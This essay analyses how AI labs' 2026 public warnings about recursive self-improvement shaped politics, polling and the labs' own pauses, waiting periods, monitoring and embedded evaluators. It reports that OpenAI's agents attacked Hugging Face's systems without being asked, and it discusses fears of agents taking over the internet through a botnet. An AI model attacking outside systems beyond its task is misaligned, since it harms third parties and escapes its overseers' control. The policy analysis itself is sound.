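Two well-informed writers made similar mistakes in September, and each mistake made the story more dramatic. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) told Fortune's readers that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every human workday, but OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote that Amodei had repeatedly urged a "global pause", but Amodei opposes a pause, and Anthropic had said only that it wanted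 the world to have the option of pausing. Readers who relied on these accounts would have thought that automation had gone further than it had, or that Anthropic had asked for more than it did.

The government issued one binding order to Anthropic in June. Goldstein reports that the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order restricted who could use the models, which has little to do with whether Claude helps build its successor.

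That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave the labs' earlier warnings little credit for politicians' growing interest. He recalled that Anthropic had strongly suspected for years that AI would transform politics, but that most policymakers had looked at what the models could do at the time and seen something like the latest consumer app. Anthropic had therefore asked for modest measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. He thought policymakers were now more open to acting because the evidence had become "undeniable", above all when Mythos Preview proved very good at finding software weaknesses.

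Amodei has an interest in describing his product as historic. But he was also admitting that years of warnings, including his own, had not persuaded many people. It is much easier for an official to check whether a model finds real security flaws than whether a forecast about 2028 is sound.

He asked for much stronger rules than before. Independent testers would have to examine every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The law would therefore have covered automated AI research, but only as one item in a test of finished models.

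### The summer incident and the September resignation

Before any such law could pass, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company unconnected to their task, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thought more capable agents that were just as badly aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

This incident is the main rival explanation for what politicians did next. The agents would presumably have attacked Hugging Face even if OpenAI had never announced a target for RSI. The attack also had a victim outside the labs, so a legislator who thought the labs' forecasts were marketing could still take it seriously. *The Argument*, an American magazine, had published a discussion among pollsters about what might make voters care more about AI. One of them said, "What I worry about is the answer to that question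 is a crisis." Another compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

The order of events fits this explanation fairly well. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, were among those who signed July's open letter on pacing AI. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Within about two months, then, Anthropic had published its data on RSI and many of the industry's leaders had jointly asked for help in slowing down. Neither seems to have caused anything like September's political reaction.

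In August a podcaster's analysis of the attack went viral. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote in the essay he published through OpenAI that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Coxon worked on the stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Thompson reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views in a day and that dozens of politicians around the world called for new AI safety rules. A week later, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a proper testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

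Coxon said he was leaving because he did not want to join a rush to build AI that improves itself. His resignation is therefore better evidence that politicians had heard about RSI specifically than the Hugging Face attack is. How much credit the labs should get is harder to judge, since he was criticising them, and people may have believed him because he gave up his job to do so.

The labs' openness probably helped in one way, by making it easier for insiders to warn the public. When Anthropic's Evan Hubinger backed Coxon up, he wrote that he feared superintelligence arising from RSI, "as we have said is happening faster than we thought". He could point to something his employer had already published. If Anthropic had kept its progress secret, he would have had to choose between staying quiet and revealing confidential information. Other insiders who spoke out that month were in the same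 position.

### What governments did

President Trump rejected the labs' case for slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. However, after a summit in September, his administration announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel would be useful if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers, but it does not limit what either country may build.

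At the end of September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) adds that the auditors would include outsiders and that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it has no legal force for now. A Newsweek commentary on the idea that the Accord was "morally binding" argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI (summarised in Newsroom America, 2026).

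The title suggests that the labs' language had reached the White House, because a president can more easily put "superintelligence" in an agreement when a company has announced it as its goal. But audits and board oversight are ordinary ways to supervise a large company, and neither stops a lab from automating its research. Mark Zuckerberg told the meeting that the public needed to be confident the technology works as intended, which a company could want for commercial reasons as much as for safety.

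Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Such a rule would not apply to a company that lets its models train their successors.

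In an announcement from his office on 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The proposal does not yet bind anyone. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

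American legislators also proposed binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban programs able to surpass human cognition and resist being shut down, Common Dreams reported. It would also halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal body had written safety rules. The main bill before Congress had gained a category for catastrophic risk from RSI by 20 November.

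None of these documents settles what persuaded the politicians. No clear case has come to light of an official naming a company's statement as the reason for a particular rule, which would be the best evidence that the labs persuaded them. Trump's order cites national security, and he signed it before Anthropic's post. Burnham's warning sounds very much like the labs' own, but scientists and campaigners had been saying similar things for years.

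### What the polls asked

The public was already worried. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

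Those figures came after the incident, the resignation and nearly a year of dated targets for automated AI research, so one might take them as a sign that the warnings had worked. But in February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Pew Research Center (2026) survey had 5,119 respondents. It also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, whereas hardly anyone in AP-NORC's results falls outside the three main answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was

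$$\frac{63}{63+19+2} = 75\%$$

in February and about 65% in September. This probably doesn't mean that people became more relaxed, because forcing the unsure to choose might have put many of them in the middle category. It does mean that the two polls offer no evidence of a rise.

In early May, YouGov (2026) found an even higher figure, 71%. In its next poll on pace, which ended three days before Anthropic published its warning, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answered "too quickly". AP-NORC's September figures were 76% and 54%. Some of the difference between the two polls must come from their wording and samples, but the gap between the parties seems to have widened. Trump's opposition to slowing down may have mattered more to Republicans than anything Pachocki or Amodei wrote.

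It is safer to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. The Annenberg Public Policy Center came close to an ideal test of the June warning. It surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The second round began 12 days after Anthropic's post and ended the day before OpenAI shut down part of its training system because of its agents' actions, so the incident probably had little effect on the answers.

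The table shows Annenberg's results alongside answers to repeated questions from Pew Research Center (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg: the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg: AI will have a negative impact on the US | 42% (Feb–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
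| Annenberg: oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (Feb–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI could end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

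Annenberg could not distinguish the first two changes from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of people who thought the government had done too little runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so the warning could have shifted opinion by a few points without the survey detecting it. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer. By contrast, opposition to data centres near people's homes rose by almost 12 points, which shows that opinion on an AI issue could change within four months.

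Pew's longer record shows a similar pattern. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then barely moved for three years. ChatGPT reached the public at the start of that jump, and OpenAI published its first warnings about superintelligence during it, so either could have contributed. By late June 2026, OpenAI's timetable and Anthropic's data had not measurably raised that share. However, Pew asked about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", and someone could fear RSI and still enjoy using a chatbot.

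Fear of extinction rose 19 points, at least among liberals, between two YouGov surveys taken three years apart. The rise could have happened at any time between them. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious in mid-September. If people had simply accepted what the labs' experts told them, conservatives should have become more worried as well.

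Much of September's polling asked about extinction within days of the resignation, during heavy news coverage of the subject. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that most Americans in a Politico poll accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. "Terrified" may be too strong, since the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself as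 a threat.

Support for regulation was also high before the labs gave any dates. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 adults, completed before OpenAI's October livestream, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

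A week after Anthropic's post, the AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, and 84% agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. People often agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so this result probably overstates their enthusiasm. The institute's own *The AI Safety Majority* found that support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how it framed the choice. By September, the headline finding in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

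None of these national polls seems to have included a question about RSI. The closest question comes from a readers' survey, California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*, in which 73% believed that advanced AI systems would produce other AI systems beyond direct human control. Those readers chose to take part, so they may have been unusually worried. A pollster could test whether the labs' message reached the public by asking people whether any company is trying to build AI that designs its own successors, and counting how many know that the answer is yes. Existing polls show that most Americans want AI to slow down, but not whether they have heard why the labs are worried.

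### Which cause did the work?

The difficulty is that the incident came after the warnings. Let $W$ be 1 if the labs have warned people and 0 if they have not, and let $I$ be 1 if there has been an alarming incident. A simple model of the political response is

$$R = aW + bI + cWI,$$

where $a$ is the effect of a warning alone, $b$ is the effect of an incident alone, and $c$ is the extra effect of an incident that people were warned about. In June there had been a warning but no incident, and the public response was small, which suggests that $a$ was small. In September there had been both, and the political response was large. This tells us that $b+c$ was large but not which of the two mattered, because nobody saw how politicians would react to a similar attack if the labs had never mentioned RSI. (Coxon's resignation, a powerful new model from OpenAI and the approaching midterm elections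 make it messier still.)

If politicians were reacting mostly to the hack itself, the labs' candour contributed little, and any frightening hack would have drawn much the same response. If they reacted mostly because the hack followed the labs' warnings, then the warnings had prepared people to see it as part of a larger danger.

The content of the proposals gives some reason to think that $c$ wasn't zero. After agents attacked a company, one would expect politicians to propose stronger security, audits and faster incident reporting, and the Accord and the American channel with China fit that description. But Burnham and the bill in Congress also singled out self-improvement, even though the attack did not involve an AI system designing its successor. That idea must have come from somewhere else, and the labs were by then its most prominent source and the only one with data from inside the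 companies.

Amodei cited both the acceleration of AI research and the attack when he called for a slower pace in September, which shows that the two reasons can reinforce each other. Because he knew what was happening at Anthropic without reading its announcements, his case is not evidence that announcements persuade outsiders.

My best guess is that more capable models and the incident created most of the urgency, while the labs' statements helped shape what politicians worried about. I credit the announcements more for the bill's RSI category than for the bill itself, and very little for the public's wish to slow AI down, which predated them.

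### Who writes the rules?

If the labs' statements shaped what politicians worried about, they may also shape the remedy. In September, OpenAI proposed that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", and promised to keep publishing such data even if no law required it. One member of the team behind the data asked other companies to publish too, according to OpenAI's introduction to the data on LessWrong.

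A legal duty to report progress would be better than voluntary posts, because a lab could no longer stop publishing when the numbers became embarrassing. But it would not limit the progress itself. A company that publishes first also has a good chance of seeing its own measures become the standard. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and hoped the field would move towards shared ones. If lawmakers required only its headline figure, which is how long its agents ran, the public would still not know whether AI had begun to choose what to research.

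People disagree about how much say the companies should have. Adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey would rather have international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists decide how advanced AI develops, and ranked technology companies fourth. But when Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the most common answer was the industry (28%), followed by state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Voters who distrust the government may see the companies as the least bad option.

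The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill shows why critics worry. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential text in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. In June, Amodei had publicly proposed that a government agency, or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government, should test frontier models. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove about a system that had not yet done anything. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

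The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The state laws matter because they were already binding, while Washington relied on voluntary rules. Amodei had written in June that Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

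The gap between the essay and the draft may have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic might have thought that a weaker bill was the most this Congress would pass. But a legislator who had learned about RSI from Anthropic and then received its bill on the subject would have had little reason to suspect that the company had asked for more in public. Critics could compare the draft with the essay only because somebody leaked the draft. In November Amodei again called for testing by the government or by licensed assessors, perhaps in answer to the critics or perhaps because he had wanted it all along.

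## Whether the warnings were followed by restraint

How a company conducts its own research is better evidence of whether it meant its warnings than the laws it proposes, because a proposed law burdens the company little until it passes. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had made enough promises about slowing down for outsiders to compare those promises with what the companies did afterward.

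| Promise | Condition | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic finds its safeguards inadequate | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2026: slow down or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | Nobody has met the condition |
| OpenAI, August 2026: pause part of its training | None | The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold |
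| OpenAI, September 2026: withhold further scaling "as needed" | OpenAI decides that it is needed | Altman was still discussing ways to slow down with staff in October |
| Anthropic, September 2026: let outside evaluators work inside the company | None | Evaluators had started by November |
| Anthropic, November 2026: wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | The model advances the frontier | Too early to tell |
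| Anthropic, November 2026: delay training its next model | None | The start moved from November to January at the earliest |

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules on which safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more dangerous models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards, whether or not its rivals paused too.

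Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development and removed "key tripwires for RSI", limits that would have triggered a response as AI took over more of the research. The institute is one of Anthropic's accusers, and its summary overstates the change, because the revised policy still had a threshold that applied if AI dramatically accelerated progress.

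Anthropic reached that threshold in the autumn. It first warned in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the definition, and on 10 November it told investors that it had. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic based its finding on expected acceleration. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration five days earlier, so outside scrutiny may have hastened the admission.

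Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic would have had to pause if it crossed the threshold before its safeguards were ready. Without the pledge, it could report the crossing and continue training.

### The June offer and its first test

In June, Anthropic made a much weaker promise in *When AI builds itself*. It said it expected to slow down or pause if its main rivals did the same and systems existed to verify that they had.

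Those verification systems would be hard to build. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the equipment has many ordinary uses, and that a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the trust and the inspection methods took decades. Anthropic said it would research verification and help build the systems. The condition is reasonable, but it means Anthropic could keep its word without ever slowing down.

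The closest thing to a test came in August, when OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This didn't break the June promise, since OpenAI had paused only part of its work and no outsider had verified the pause. But less than four weeks later, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. If he was right, Anthropic also had good reason to slow down in August.

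### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early tests of Astra, then unreleased. The tests suggested that Astra might be "critical" at hacking, the most dangerous level in OpenAI's safety policy.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. During that time, it strengthened the security of its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while continuing smaller ones. OpenAI wrote in its newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

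The technology writer M.G. Siegler compared the moment to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But Siegler conceded in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down, so nothing stopped them from overtaking each other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the worrying test results.

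OpenAI's own data give a better idea of how much the restriction on Astra slowed things down. Growth in the computing power for other models made up for about 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models. That growth was 17.2%, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. If all these figures cover the same work, one can calculate the total. Let $A$ be the computing power that Astra-class models used before the fall and $O$ what the others used. Then

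$$0.172\,O = 0.85 \times 0.592\,A,$$

so $O$ was about 2.9 times $A$, and Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. The total fell by $0.15 \times 0.592\,A$, or about 2%.

OpenAI imposed the restriction because it was worried about what one model could do to other people's computers, and shifting the work to weaker models may well have made an attack less likely. But the restriction slowed AI research as a whole by only 2%.

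The least-noticed part of OpenAI's response may turn out to be the most expensive. OpenAI now runs a new monitoring system on its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the computing that work needs, and it has said it won't pass the cost on to customers. If it can't get more computers to make up for this, it can do only five sixths as much of the monitored work as before, which is like losing two months a year. OpenAI will probably buy more computers, but it will still have to pay for the extra computing whenever it does monitored work.

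### The September calls to slow down

On 6 September, Pachocki warned that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" and promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". The promise is stronger than Anthropic's June offer in one way, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI decides what is needed, and Pachocki named no test result that would force it to stop.

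"For much longer" also leaves OpenAI room to continue at full speed for a while. Its use of coding agents had grown quickly that year, from a modest level in January to more than $600 of computing a day for the median researcher by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. On the same day as Pachocki's essay, OpenAI wrote that the benefits of automated research did not mean that "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It had still not named any condition under which it would give up the March 2028 target.

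Amodei called for a slowdown six days after Pachocki. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He therefore proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

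He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and he committed the company to it immediately. The other two steps depended on people he did not control.

Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all supported the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs most of their chips, opposed it, and then Washington dismissed it as a hoax. The executives gave up very little by supporting the plan at that stage, because its second step needed the government's help. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult.

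A month later the labs still had no agreement. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

### Evaluators, and three dismissals

Embedded evaluators matter because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. Under Amodei's plan, they would examine a company's training process as well as its finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Government supervisors already sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way.

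Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, so it kept this promise within about eleven weeks. But the company had just redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A bank can't normally control what its supervisor reports in this way. An evaluator protects the public much less if it can't publish evidence that a lab has broken a promise.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns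 or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules were. Both could be partly true, because someone could break a confidentiality rule while trying to do what an evaluator needs. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its remaining staff may now be more cautious with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that harm by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators.

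The dismissals fit badly with what OpenAI had published a month earlier. Pachocki wanted safety standards that auditors could enforce, and the company had argued that the public needed to know what was happening inside labs. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI was more willing to publish its own measurements than to let its safety staff speak freely to an outside evaluator.

### What Anthropic did in November

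Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed a law and steps that Anthropic would take by itself. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on RSI, and limit the training or release of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. According to Parekh, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they released it. Covering internal use matters for RSI because a lab can use a model to improve its successor without ever selling it.

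Amodei also wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. This was a clear improvement for critics of Anthropic's leaked October draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws.

The speed limit Amodei suggested is a waiting period, 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times.

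Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. It planned to use the time to improve alignment and to make the model's weights harder to steal. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic moved several of its most senior capabilities researchers to safety work and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei called these steps experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

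He argued that six weeks was a lot in a race in which American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would make it lose nearly half its lead. The real loss may be smaller, because its researchers can keep looking for better training methods during the delay and use them in January. The delay looks short compared with the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared agents might become able to take over the internet, since six weeks is between about a tenth and a quarter of that time.

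### Häggström's 84 days

The 14-day wait left the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström supposed that once RSI takes off, it would take six more generations of Claude to produce AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. If Anthropic waited 14 days each time, the world would gain

$$6 \times 14 = 84 \text{ days},$$

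or less than three months. The same calculation for the legal waiting period gives between $6 \times 60 = 360$ and $6 \times 90 = 540$ days.

Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumptions, the law would add about a year to a year and a half, which reaches the lower end of that range. Anthropic's voluntary wait would add less than three months.

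Häggström chose assumptions that are generous to Anthropic. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate, and with three the wait would add only 42 days. He also assumes that AI research stops completely during each wait and that no improvements pile up for Anthropic to use as soon as it ends. In fact, Anthropic's staff could carry on with the previous model. If they work at a fraction $f$ of the speed that the new model would allow, then $n$ waits of $w$ days each add

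$$n\,w\,(1-f).$$

If $f$ is 0.8, an invented value, six 14-day waits add only about 17 days and six waits under the law add 72 to 108 days, so neither would give Amodei his extra year.

Fixed waits are more useful if AI starts to improve very quickly. A two-week wait would barely matter if a new generation took six months to develop, but would double the time if it took two weeks. Even if a lab could train a new model instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. The legal version could therefore restrain an intelligence explosion much better than one would expect from the number of days alone, as long as the lab couldn't make great progress with its older models.

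Amodei presented the 14 days as "a first small step". He still opposes stopping altogether. If Anthropic alone waited longer, it could lose the lead, whereas a law would make its American rivals wait as well. A trial might also expose problems before the law applies to everyone. For example, Anthropic will have to decide which research counts as improving a model's abilities. This is difficult because methods such as training on human feedback make models both better behaved and more useful.

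This doesn't satisfy Häggström, who thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. In September he compared the labs to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. He wants the driver to stop, but after reading the second essay he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down only to 85.

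He therefore supports a policy its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander argued against it in November. Häggström recommends the replies by Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

The disagreement depends largely on how close Anthropic's rivals are. Suppose Anthropic would build a dangerous system first, and its nearest rival would build one 30 days later. If Anthropic waits 84 days and the rival doesn't, the world gains only 30 days, because the rival gets there first. Anthropic's wait gains the full 84 days only if it is at least that far ahead, or if its example persuades the others to wait. Häggström could reply that 30 days is still worth having, and that a leading lab which stopped and explained why might persuade governments to stop the rest. Amodei could reply that the rival might be less careful.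 But both arguments are reasons to prefer a wait that applies to every lab.

### Whether a public promise is harder to break

People who welcome the labs' openness hope that a company will find it harder to abandon a promise once everyone has heard it. Let $K$ be what it costs a company to keep a promise, $R$ what it loses if people notice that it has broken the promise, and $d$ the chance that they notice. A company that cares only about its own interests keeps its word when

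$$K < d\,R.$$

Making a promise in public raises $d$ and probably $R$, but this was not enough to save Anthropic's pause pledge. Anyone could read the policy, so $d$ was close to 1, but investors did not punish the company for changing it. Three months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion. By then $K$ was also much larger than in 2023, because a pause would have interrupted a business whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

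OpenAI's record is similar. It disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising the project four years and a share of its computing power. But it announced that its automated research intern was finished in the month it had promised. OpenAI judged that result itself, and a few cases don't prove much. Still, the difference makes sense, because competition pushes labs to build, which makes a promise to build something easier to keep than a promise to wait.

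The pause pledge also required no sacrifice from Anthropic until its models became dangerous enough to trigger it, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. The measures of November 2026, by contrast, require a sacrifice immediately. Even if Anthropic starts pretraining in January as planned, it can't recover the weeks it has already waited.

The 14-day wait is easier to abandon. Because Amodei called it an experiment, Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise, so $R$ is low. Outsiders can't see which model Anthropic's researchers use on a given day, so $d$ would also be low without evaluators inside the company. Anthropic could raise both by publishing how long the experiment will last and by letting evaluators report any breach without its approval.

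Publicity did make the retreat in February more embarrassing. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute used the dropped pledge as evidence against the company. Amodei announced the new measures less than two weeks later, and he may have been responding to the critics. But in September he had promised further steps, and Anthropic had planned to start the postponed training in November, so it had probably begun to consider a delay before the institute published anything.

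If Anthropic had made its 2023 pledge privately, it could have dropped the pledge without anyone noticing. Outsiders learned something from the public pledge, even though they couldn't enforce it. A law would change a lab's incentives much more, because a regulator could block the next model of a lab that ignored a legal waiting period, and the lab's rivals would have to wait too.
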